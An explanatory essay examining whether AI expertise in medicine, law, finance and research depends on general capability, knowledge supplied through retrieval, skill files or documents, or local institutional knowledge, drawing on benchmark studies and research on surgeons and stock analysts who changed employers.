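If nine of the 15 doctors on the panel choose +1, four choose +2 and two choose 0, then an answer of +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 0.44 and 0 earns 0.22. The doctors never have to give reasons, so the test can capture judgement that they couldn't put into words.

In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. Models trained to reason at length tended to choose extreme ratings, as though one finding nearly settled the matter. This is some of the most direct evidence that models had learned textbook knowledge better than the judgment doctors gain in practice. However, the models are now old,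 and a candidate who disagrees with the panel loses marks even when the panel is wrong.

In 2026, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran followed up their war crimes experiment by giving GPT-5 another task that researchers had already given to federal judges, deciding which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. Judges' written opinions justify their decisions by law and seldom mention sympathy, so the text omits some of what influences them. GPT-5's decisions fit the reasoning in such opinions better than they fit the judges' actual decisions. A model could in principle infer the missing influences from the pattern of outcomes, but GPT-5 may not have done so, or its post-training may have taught it to apply rules strictly.

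The most detailed 2026 test of judgement comes from AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to fail at this work. But the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

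The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the drafts.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so the agents had most of the relevant criticisms in writing. A lack of tacit knowledge may therefore not fully explain their failure. The AI reviewers listed fatal flaws beside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. This looks like what Collins calls mismatched salience, since the agents had the information but didn't know which parts mattered most. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether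 to call the failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early idea.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in one model or its software is a less likely cause, though stronger models have come out since.

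Published papers may be part of the problem, because they present the approach that worked and leave out most of the months spent on others. A model trained on them sees few examples of a researcher deciding to give up on an idea. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the notebooks, rejected drafts and internal emails from earlier projects. If the agent then abandoned bad ideas sooner, much of what it had lacked was relational knowledge that nobody had shown it. If it still defended its bad ideas, it must have lacked something else.

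## Can professional knowledge be supplied at the time of use instead of by training?

Researchers could give an agent the notebooks from earlier projects or, more generally, keep a model fixed and change only the documents it can read. Such experiments test the thesis quite directly. If a general model performs like a specialist when given the right documents, then domain knowledge is a separate input that anyone can add to general capability. A gain shows that the documents contained something the model lacked. As with extra training, the lack of a gain is harder to interpret, because the model may already have learned the material.

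### How retrieval works and where it fails

For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical students and junior doctors check every stage of a typical medical retrieval system on 200 questions, including one about whether poison ivy is contagious.

The first stage, indexing, happens before anyone asks a question. The system splits its library into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. This library contained PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The system cannot find information that its library lacks, and a badly placed split can separate a dose from the condition it applies to.

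When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and scores each passage by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for how much the text is about something called poison ivy and one for how much it is about infection. The question might be (0.9, 0.3). A passage on the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, at (1.0, 0), would score 0.90, while a passage explaining that the rash is an allergic reaction, at (0.5, 0.9), would score 0.72. Real vectors capture much finer distinctions, but the system did fetch passages about the villain, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B used some of that material in its answer.

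The system then ranks the passages and keeps the best, in this case 16. Only 21.8% of them contained anything essential to a good answer, and for 31% of questions none did. Keeping more passages brings in more of the essential facts but also more irrelevant text.

Next, the system puts the passages into the model's context along with the question, and the model has to choose which ones to use. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. All 16 passages contained 40.7% of the essential facts, while the ones GPT-4o cited contained 30.6%.

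A model can cite a real source that does not support its answer. GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not address its safety. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies of that product, also found errors of interpretation despite accurate citations.

### When retrieval makes medical answers worse

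Kim and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. Answers became more complete when the retrieval system found an essential fact and the model cited it. When the system missed the fact, the models tended to leave out facts they had included without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B's coverage of these missed facts fell from 46.7% to 39.4%.

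They then built a better system, which had the model answer unaided and searched with that answer instead of the original question. A filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2,374 exam-style questions and on 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals.

| Model | Exams, no retrieval | Typical retrieval | Improved retrieval | Cases, no retrieval | Typical retrieval | Improved retrieval |
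|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The weakest model gained the most from retrieval, while the strongest did best without it. Llama-3.1-8B with improved retrieval still did worse than the larger Llama with none, so retrieval did not make up for a weaker model.

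In the invented equation for performance, a strong reasoner gains more from a library than a weak one if both gain the same amount of knowledge from it. These results don't refute the equation, because GPT-5.4 had probably already learned most of what the library contained, so the passages could add little and could still mislead it. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and add that their tests rarely involved new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's own records, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much published medicine strong models already contain than of whether domain knowledge is separable.

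### Legal research with and without the law

Law is a better test, because a legal answer often depends on a particular statute or judgment that a model is unlikely to remember exactly. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law that practising lawyers wrote around new sets of facts. Each model answered once from memory and once as an agent with web search, a case-law database and tools for reading what it found.

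With these tools, the model can do agentic search, in which it searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or stop. In one question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the lease makes the payments unconditional. The trucking company wants to know whether it can stop paying. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls to produce its answer. It searched the web and the case law to frame the issue, read the main provisions and decisions, and pulled out specific passages. All eight of its citations were sound, but it missed one of the 12 points the lawyers required.

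Other models failed on the same question for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and covered every point but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database and earned 76% of the marks from web searches alone. More searching wasn't associated with better results across the whole test either. Kimi made by far the most calls per question and got 15.5% of answers fully right, while Claude made about a quarter as many and got 42.9%.

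Letting a model decide when to stop searching seems to help. In *Legal-R1* (2026), a small model performed better in tests when it planned its own legal searches than when it was forced to search exactly once or three times. The forced versions also had different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

Drozdov and colleagues also show how much a weak and a strong model each gain from having the law. An answer was fully right only if it met every criterion (9.4 on average) and its citations were correct. The table also gives partial credit, the percentage of available marks earned.

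| Model and measure | From memory | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, fully right | 8.7 | 42.9 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, fully right | 2.2 | 12.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, partial credit | 63.0 | 85.4 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, partial credit | 42.6 | 68.0 | 25 |

On both measures, the worst of the 13 models with tools scored higher than the best without them. This is strong evidence that much of legal knowledge can be supplied separately from general capability. Whether stronger models benefit more from the tools depends on how answers are marked. Claude gained more than three times as much as GPT-5.4-mini in fully correct answers, but slightly less in partial credit. All-or-nothing marking magnifies improvements near the top, where a few more points can make an answer fully correct.

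Some of the gain may come from the rules of the test. An answer with a single bad link was marked wrong, and a model working from memory is unlikely to recall web addresses. The models without tools also had to answer in one go, so the two groups differed in more than access to the law.

Access to the law did not make the models reliable either. They got 20.4% of answers fully right on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% on other questions. This gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. No lawyers took the test under the same conditions, so the results don't show how the models compare with specialists. Harvey has collected harder case-law problems that leading models fail even with web search, but it selected those problems because the models failed them.

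### Adding only a case-law database

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, isolated the database by giving one Qwen model more tools in stages. The model wrote 72 long reports on Chinese law, first with no search, then with a search of statutes, then with case law as well, and finally with the web too. One score measured how much legal evidence the reports supplied. The other, which they call trust, averaged this product over all citations:

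trust in a citation = existence × fidelity × applicability

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. If a judgment is real and the report described it accurately, but it only half supported the claim, it might score 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Adding case law raised the evidence score from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The reports cited four cases in total when the model had no search tools and 146 when it could search case law. A judgment is harder to use correctly than a statute, because the writer has to decide which facts mattered to the result. The model still needed that skill even when the database supplied the judgments. Adding web access lowered the evidence score to 0.42, perhaps because the model then cited half as many cases.

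### Putting the whole document in the context

A developer who already has the right document can skip the search and give the model the whole text, since many current models have a context long enough for hundreds of pages. This avoids the risk that a search will miss the relevant passage, but the model still has to identify what matters in the text.

Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, tested whether knowledge can be supplied at the time of use with French exams in which sixth-year medical students critique a research article only about ten pages long. Models answered 534 multiple-choice questions with the full article, only its abstract, or neither. With the full article, the best model, GPT-4.1, chose exactly the right set of answers 49% of the time. Removing the article lowered the models' scores by 5 to 15 percentage points.

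The models did worst on questions about a study's limitations and relatively well on its design and methods. An article usually states the study's design, but readers often have to work out its weaknesses themselves. Under the exam's own marking, GPT-4.1 scored 68%, just below the 70% that students need, and 71% when prompted to reason first. Bonzi and colleagues left out the figures, which probably hurt the models on statistics. Newer models would very likely do better.

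### Written procedures

Developers can supply procedural knowledge in a similar way, through skill files. A skill file is a set of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes packaged with scripts, templates and examples. The agent first reads a short description of the skill, then opens the full instructions if they look relevant.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran agents on 87 tasks with and without skill files that people had written or selected. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and a program checked the results. On average, the files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3% on the nine finance and economics tasks, and from 40.5% to 53.0% on 14 office tasks. The benchmark had no category for medicine or law.

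One finance task was to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US financial regulator. No system managed it unaided. When given a skill file that explained where to get the filings, how to read their layout and how to compare one quarter with another, the systems passed 68.5% of the time. At least in this case, much of what the models lacked was knowledge that someone could write down in a few pages.

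The average gain probably overstates what a typical user would get. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference, and the files came from the best quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents choose from 34,000 skills. The agents often failed to load the right one, and without the hand-picked files they did little better than with no skills.

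Skill files can also lower performance, as they did on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because the file prescribed a heavy or unsuitable method. On an exam-timetabling task, for example, the agents followed a generic recipe instead of the better approach they would otherwise have used.

Li and colleagues also had three systems write their own skill files before attempting each task. These files lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no files, while expert files raised them by 18 to 25 on the same systems. If the strong form of the thesis were right, a capable model with enough domain knowledge should be able to work out a decent procedure. On an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written files lowered pass rates by only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026).

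A closer look at 12 of the runs weakens this evidence against the strong form. In ten of them, the agent never opened the file. In another task, writing the file used up the time for doing the work. There were also real errors of content. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, one agent wrote a script that accepted implausible readings and left out a cross-check from the expert's file. The test is also limited because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote each file after seeing the task and used it immediately. Experts usually write down a procedure after doing the work many times, and the agents had no such experience.

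### Changing the weights instead

Knowledge can instead be trained into a model's parameters. Bonzi and colleagues tested both approaches on the same exam. Medical training raised one general model's score by 1 percentage point and lowered another's by 6, while having the article raised models' scores by 5 to 15 points. The comparison is biased towards supplied text because the questions were about those particular articles.

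*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version tuned on medical data, on terms from patients' notes, which medical training ought to help with. When choosing a term's definition from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. When judging whether a word was jargon, meaning that a layperson probably wouldn't understand it, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

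The medical model mislabeled many ordinary words as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". This mistake accounted for 367 of the 368 items that only this model got wrong. The model was also overconfident on both tasks.

To find out why, Keng and Sun split each answer's score into contributions from the model's components, such as its attention heads, which pass information between words:

score for an answer = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

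Here c is how strongly a component pushes towards that answer, and each weight w is normally 1. Mostly the same components mattered in both models, so the medical training didn't seem to have moved the knowledge elsewhere, but it had made some components push harder towards "jargon". When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights to improve accuracy, one attention head's weight fell to about zero, and the model stopped calling "tablet" jargon. Its accuracy on the second task rose to 56.1%, closing about half the gap.

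The study shows less than it first appears to, partly because spotting jargon depends on knowing what laypeople understand, which isn't quite medical knowledge. Keng and Sun also compared only one pair of small models, which differed in more than the medical subject of the extra training, and their method misses one component's effects through another. Still, the definition task gives no sign that this medical training taught the model new medical vocabulary. Training on hospital records has worked better.

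### The limits of reading

Retrieval can't fetch a document that nobody has written. It also partly depends on the expertise it is meant to supply, because the model has to know what to look for. In one case that Kim and colleagues describe, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. The model first guessed parvovirus, so the improved system searched for evidence on parvovirus and never fetched anything on ehrlichiosis. A doctor who had seen a few such children might have known to ask about ticks.

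Practising a procedure also teaches things that reading it doesn't. Even with good skill files, the agents in SkillsBench failed about half the time, and many of the failures came after they had opened the right file. A nurse who has followed a written protocol a hundred times has also learned when it doesn't fit. A model that reads the same protocol has learned nothing from earlier cases unless someone has saved notes from them, revised the protocol or trained the model on them.

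## How much of professional work depends on knowledge of one institution or place?

Local knowledge is often the hardest kind to supply as documents, because much of it is private and some of it has never been written down. Researchers can estimate how much it matters by following professionals who work in more than one place. If general capability and domain knowledge made up nearly all of expertise, a good surgeon should get similar results at any two hospitals of similar quality.

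### Surgeons with more than one hospital

In the mid-1990s, about 30% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons operated at two or more hospitals in any given quarter. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), Huckman and Pisano used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. They estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital varied with the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at that hospital and, separately, at other hospitals, adjusting for the patient's age and condition.

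By their estimates, ten additional recent operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10.5% lower odds of death, compared with only 0.7% lower odds for ten additional operations at other hospitals. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 18 operations, at the same hospital was associated with a drop of 0.34 percentage points in a typical patient's risk of death, from 1.8%. The estimate for other hospitals is imprecise, with a margin of error from a 10% reduction in the odds to a 9% increase, so practice elsewhere may have helped somewhat. But the difference between the two effects was statistically significant at the 3% level.

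One surgeon lost 1 of 143 patients at his main hospital and 5 of 74 at a second. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, his death rate was still five times as high at the second hospital, though Huckman and Pisano chose this example because it was extreme.

Factors other than local knowledge could explain this finding. Surgeons may do most of their work wherever their results are already best. Using the previous quarter's volume ensures that it isn't a consequence of this quarter's deaths, but doesn't rule out a long-standing preference of this kind. Huckman and Pisano also couldn't tell whether a surgeon had learned to work with a team or had suited it from the start. A busy surgeon may also get the best anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of influence, volume at the hospital still mattered, but its effect no longer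 differed significantly from that of volume elsewhere. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), accordingly describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

The total effect is modest. Huckman and Pisano calculated that having every surgeon operate only at their main hospital would have prevented about 12 of the state's 598 yearly deaths after bypass surgery. Surgeons evidently carried most of their ability from one hospital to the next.

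### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts' performance seems to suffer more when they change employers. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best between 1988 and 1996. An analyst who changes banks usually stays in New York, covers the same companies and writes for the same investors, so the employer is the main thing that changes. Yet 46% of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move, and performance fell by about 20% on average. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

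| Type of move | Share of movers | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often didn't fall, but didn't improve either |

A later journal article on star analysts, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports that the overall decline lasted at least five years. Analysts who moved with members of their team showed no significant decline.

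Analysts who changed banks lost resources as well as knowledge. One who left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there could have found in under an hour. The new bank also lacked industry data that had been readily available at Merrill. The two-year dip after moves between similar banks is probably the best guide to the value of local knowledge, because resources changed least in those moves. But some of that dip may have come from new colleagues, who often resented the star's pay and withheld information.

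The rankings are based on votes by investors, who judge service and accessibility as well as forecasts. An analyst who moves to a firm with a weaker sales team could lose votes without getting worse at analysis. Stars may also move at their peak, when a decline is likely anyway. Those who move may be unusual, since *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* (Groysberg, Nanda and Prats, 2007) found that stars were less likely than other analysts to join another firm. But if the decline were only a return to normal after a lucky run, analysts who brought their teams should have declined too.

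How much performance drops after a move also depends on the job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* reports that wide receivers in American football, who have to coordinate with a quarterback, tended to do worse after changing teams, while punters, who kick the ball more or less alone, did not.

### Becker and Hayek

In the early 1960s, the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which raises productivity only at the firm that provides it. He argued that workers pay for general training, often through lower wages, because an employer who paid for it could lose the investment if the worker left. Firms pay for at least part of specific training because rivals can't use it.

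Becker's distinction helps explain why years of experience predict so little in hiring research, and it also suggests who will pay to train AI systems. A frontier developer can train a model on good legal memos and sell it to every law firm, but a hospital is the only buyer with much reason to pay for a model trained on its own referral routes.

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. The shipper has to know which ship has space this week, but he doesn't need a theory of trade. Hayek thought no central planner could use such knowledge, because it is scattered among many people and out of date by the time anyone has compiled it. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

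A model trained once for all its customers resembles Hayek's central planner in some ways. But his argument is about where a decision-maker gets information, and an AI agent with access to a hospital's live records and messages could get information locally too.

### What there is to know in one workplace

The following examples sort local knowledge by how an outsider could get it.

| | Already written | Could be written | Changes as people negotiate |
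|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Approved drugs, on-call rota, referral forms | Which clinic actually answers urgent referrals | Whether intensive care will take a borderline patient tonight |
| Law firm | Precedents, past advice, clients' billing rules | Which clauses an old client always refuses, and why | How far the other side will move on liability |
| Bank | Lending policy, approval limits, account codes | Why the bank refused a borrower with good figures | How much risk the credit committee will accept this quarter |

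Access to the files is enough to learn what is in the first column. Learning what is in the second requires someone to write it down, or a system that can work it out from many past cases. Nobody can write down what is in the third in advance, because the answers don't exist until people have argued about them. A newcomer can still ask, and knowing whom to ask belongs mostly to the second column.

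Even routine work can depend on knowledge of one company. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), a computer scientist's post about accounting software, gives the example of assigning an invoice to the right internal account. A general model can read the supplier's name, the date and the total. But the invoice rarely shows the customer's own account codes, because the supplier doesn't know them. The reason for an unusual charge may be in an old email. Different clerks code similar invoices differently, the rules change, and the finished record seldom shows why a clerk chose a code.

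### Mapping the work or training on results

In *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage*, a 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick considers whether a company should untangle its own processes before it brings in AI. He retells Ruthanne Huising's study of employees who mapped how their companies really worked. They found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated effort and semi-official ways of getting things done, and one chief executive put his head down on the table when he was shown such a map.

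Companies usually automate work by making such a map and building a system around it. Mollick's alternative is to train AI only on results. The company would define a good sales report, and the system would find its own way to produce one. If that worked, undocumented procedures might hardly matter, and a company's hard-won routines would give it less of an advantage. Mollick leaves open which approach will work better.

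He asked two agents to chart chess ratings: Manus, which relied on elaborate handwritten instructions, and ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained by rewarding good final results. ChatGPT agent found better sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while Manus's spreadsheet had errors. This demonstration doesn't settle the question, because the task used public information and didn't involve any institution.

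Deciding what counts as a good result in an organisation often takes local knowledge. A sales report may be good because it answers a question that one director always asks. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* adds that a company would have to record the interactions that produce a result, or a model can't learn which actions affect it. Learning by trial and error also requires many errors, and a hospital can't send thousands of patients to the wrong clinic so that a model can learn the right one. Training a model on results alone is much more plausible for invoices, where mistakes do little harm and an accountant can reverse them.

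### Local legal referrals

A November 2026 evaluation by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested models on local knowledge that is mostly public. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, the published part covered 252 scenarios about civil legal problems in six American states. GPT-5 played a person seeking help, and another AI system marked each conversation against rubrics written by legal-aid experts. The 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of the criteria for identifying a specific service, such as a nearby legal-aid group or court help centre.

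The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, so lack of access is a poor explanation for most of the gap. 21 of the 23 models included a national directory in at least 70% of their final responses, which may leave the person to find out which organisation covers their county. Perhaps the directories rank higher in searches, or developers have trained models to give safe, general referrals. The criteria for referrals may also have been stricter, since a correct explanation can take many forms but a referral has to name a suitable organisation.

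None of this suggests that the need for local knowledge is a lasting barrier. A legal-aid charity could keep a list of services by county, with opening hours and eligibility rules, and put it in the model's context. But someone would have to keep the list current, and it wouldn't show that an office had stopped taking eviction cases this month unless the office reported it.

### A sepsis alert at another hospital

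Models trained on patient records can depend on local habits without anyone intending it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records company Epic supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals. Epic had reported that when only one of two patients developed sepsis, the model gave that patient the higher risk score 76% to 83% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

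Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the difference. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and doctors' treatment decisions, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A 2024 follow-up by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggests another cause. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% using scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues suspected that the scores reflected doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered. If so, the model's accuracy would vary with how early each hospital's doctors order those tests.

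In 2022, Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. That fits the idea that a system can learn local patterns once it has the records, but local training wouldn't help much if the model's predictions still depended on doctors already being suspicious. Some models, such as the hospital model of Jiang and colleagues, stay accurate when moved to a new site.

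### Studying a law firm's files

In research for its Tenet model, Harvey tested whether a model can learn one firm's past work. The company created about 100 million tokens (very roughly 75 million words) of synthetic client matters and set tasks that required finding relevant precedents among them. Ordinary models searched the same files from scratch for every question.

Harvey and a partner, Engram, first had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters study the files. The model explored them, condensed what it found into a million tokens of organised notes, and then trained on material it had generated from them, which stored some of the knowledge in its parameters. This raised the share of criteria the model met by more than 15% and cut the tokens it used on completed tasks by 58%. Harvey reports that the small model was then competitive with leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost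 per question.

Harvey also compared additional study with longer reasoning. With more study, the Qwen model gave better answers using fewer tokens. When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned for longer without having studied, it used more tokens for smaller gains. This is some evidence that familiarity with a firm is a separate part of expertise, that extra reasoning is an inefficient substitute for it, and that a machine can acquire it by reading.

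The experiment favoured reading, however, because the synthetic files contained everything the model needed. A real firm's files wouldn't show that a partner regrets a certain clause and has told colleagues never to reuse it. Real firms also have to keep some clients' papers from lawyers who act for those clients' opponents. Search software can check each lawyer's permissions, but stopping a model from using something stored in its parameters is much harder.

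### Learning on the job

Harvey's model was trained before deployment, whereas employees also learn from their mistakes on the job. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this difference explains why language models had changed office work so little. In his view, people become valuable by building up context and noticing their own failures over months, while a model begins each session without that experience. If he is right, a lack of local knowledge will still limit a model even when it has access to every file.

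The simplest remedy is to have an agent save notes and reread them. Notes from real attempts might help more than the untested instructions that agents wrote for themselves in SkillsBench. *Depth Over Breadth* proposes a system that codes routine invoices and passes uncertain cases to an accountant, whose corrections become training data. The post gives no results, and clerks who disagree would give the system conflicting corrections. But the system could get a lot of feedback. If a company handled 500 invoices a day and its staff corrected 10% of the system's answers, they would make about 1,000 corrections in a month of 20 working days.

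An AI system would have a further advantage over the analysts who took two years to recover. Every analyst who joins a bank has to learn how it works, but once one copy of a model had learned this, the other copies at that bank could use its notes. The learning would have to start again at the next bank.

The problem with written knowledge looks mostly like a lack of access, and the same may soon be true of frequent tasks with quick corrections. I don't expect this for decisions that people negotiate. An intensive care unit may decide whether to take a borderline patient only a few times a week, and the record will probably show the decision but not who persuaded whom. An agent would have to take part in those conversations to learn from them, and staff would have to be willing to tell it things. The star analysts' new colleagues were often unwilling to share what they knew, and employees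 who expect a system to replace them have even less reason to do so.

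## Where do purpose-built AI systems still do better?

A purpose-built system can have an advantage over a stronger general model if it has learned from one firm's files. Purpose-built systems also lead in some tests of clinical advice, long legal tasks and medical images. These leads count against the thesis only if they come from something other than general capability and written knowledge, so the reason for each lead matters more than its size.

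### Harmful advice in real consultations

An American family doctor who is unsure about a patient can often send a specialist a written question instead of making a referral. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) turned 100 such consultations at Stanford into a test of AI advice, which they thoroughly revised in July 2026. For each case, eight general models proposed possible actions, both good and bad, and physicians reduced these to about 42 distinct options. Three physicians then rated each option from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). In a simple urinary infection, failing to prescribe a suitable antibiotic would be an error of omission, while prescribing opioids would be an error of commission.

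Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that an answer includes, and precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate. The main score combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a severe weight (24), two with a moderate weight (8 each) and four with a mild weight (1 each), for a total of 44. An answer that leaves out only one moderate action has a recall of 36/44, or 82%, while one that leaves out only the severe action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%.

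Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical products that retrieve medical literature. The clinical products made potentially severe errors in the fewest cases. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the company's own product, LiSA, had the lowest rate (2.9%) and the highest overall score (86.15%). The worst system made potentially severe errors in 24.6% of cases, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

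As a group, the clinical products also outscored the four leading general models with every prompt the researchers used. Their lead is smaller than the gap between 2.9% and 24.6%, because 24.6% is the figure for the worst system in the test. The four clinical products did not differ significantly from one another on severe errors.

The vendors still argued about the ranking. Doximity's head of medical AI announced a win over OpenEvidence in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). In *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that a rigorous study wouldn't let an AI system with a perfect memory ask for a re-test. Wu and colleagues report that one vendor asked for a repeat because its system was in the middle of an update, and that they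 published both results.

It is less clear why the clinical products did better. Retrieval alone probably doesn't explain it, because Kim and colleagues found that it made GPT-5.4 less accurate on published cases. Hidden instructions probably explain part of the lead. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, probably because the clinical products' developers had already written careful instructions. But the clinical products still stayed ahead, and their scores fell less when the researchers added irrelevant details to a case. Mullie credits Doximity's result to a literature index refreshed daily, medical calculators, and corrections from practising physicians, but nobody has tested these factors separately.

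The study also adds to the suspicion that testing OpenEvidence through its web page lowered its scores in the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues. Wu and colleagues entered some cases into clinical products both by hand and through an API. Scores from manual testing were lower every time, although the tests took place on different dates.

These error rates don't predict harm to patients. An AI judge compared each answer with the list of options and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. General models also proposed the options and marked the answers, which might have biased the results towards general models. Any such bias would make the clinical products' lead more impressive.

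In a randomised trial with the same cases, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4. They still scored below frontier models working alone, largely because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have outscored GPT-5.4, so the physicians knew to do some useful things that the model had missed.

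### A perfect score on an exam

OpenEvidence's Darwin model, released as a research preview in September 2026, answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly in the company's own test. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the general models' scores as 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means they got two, five and six questions wrong, respectively.

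If two systems were equally good, a question that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either. The chance that both of Fable's errors would favour Darwin is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, so the result is no evidence that Darwin is better than Fable. For GPT-5.6 Sol's six errors, the chance is 1 in 64, which is some evidence of a real difference. However, a difference of under one percentage point on public exam questions is of little use to a doctor.

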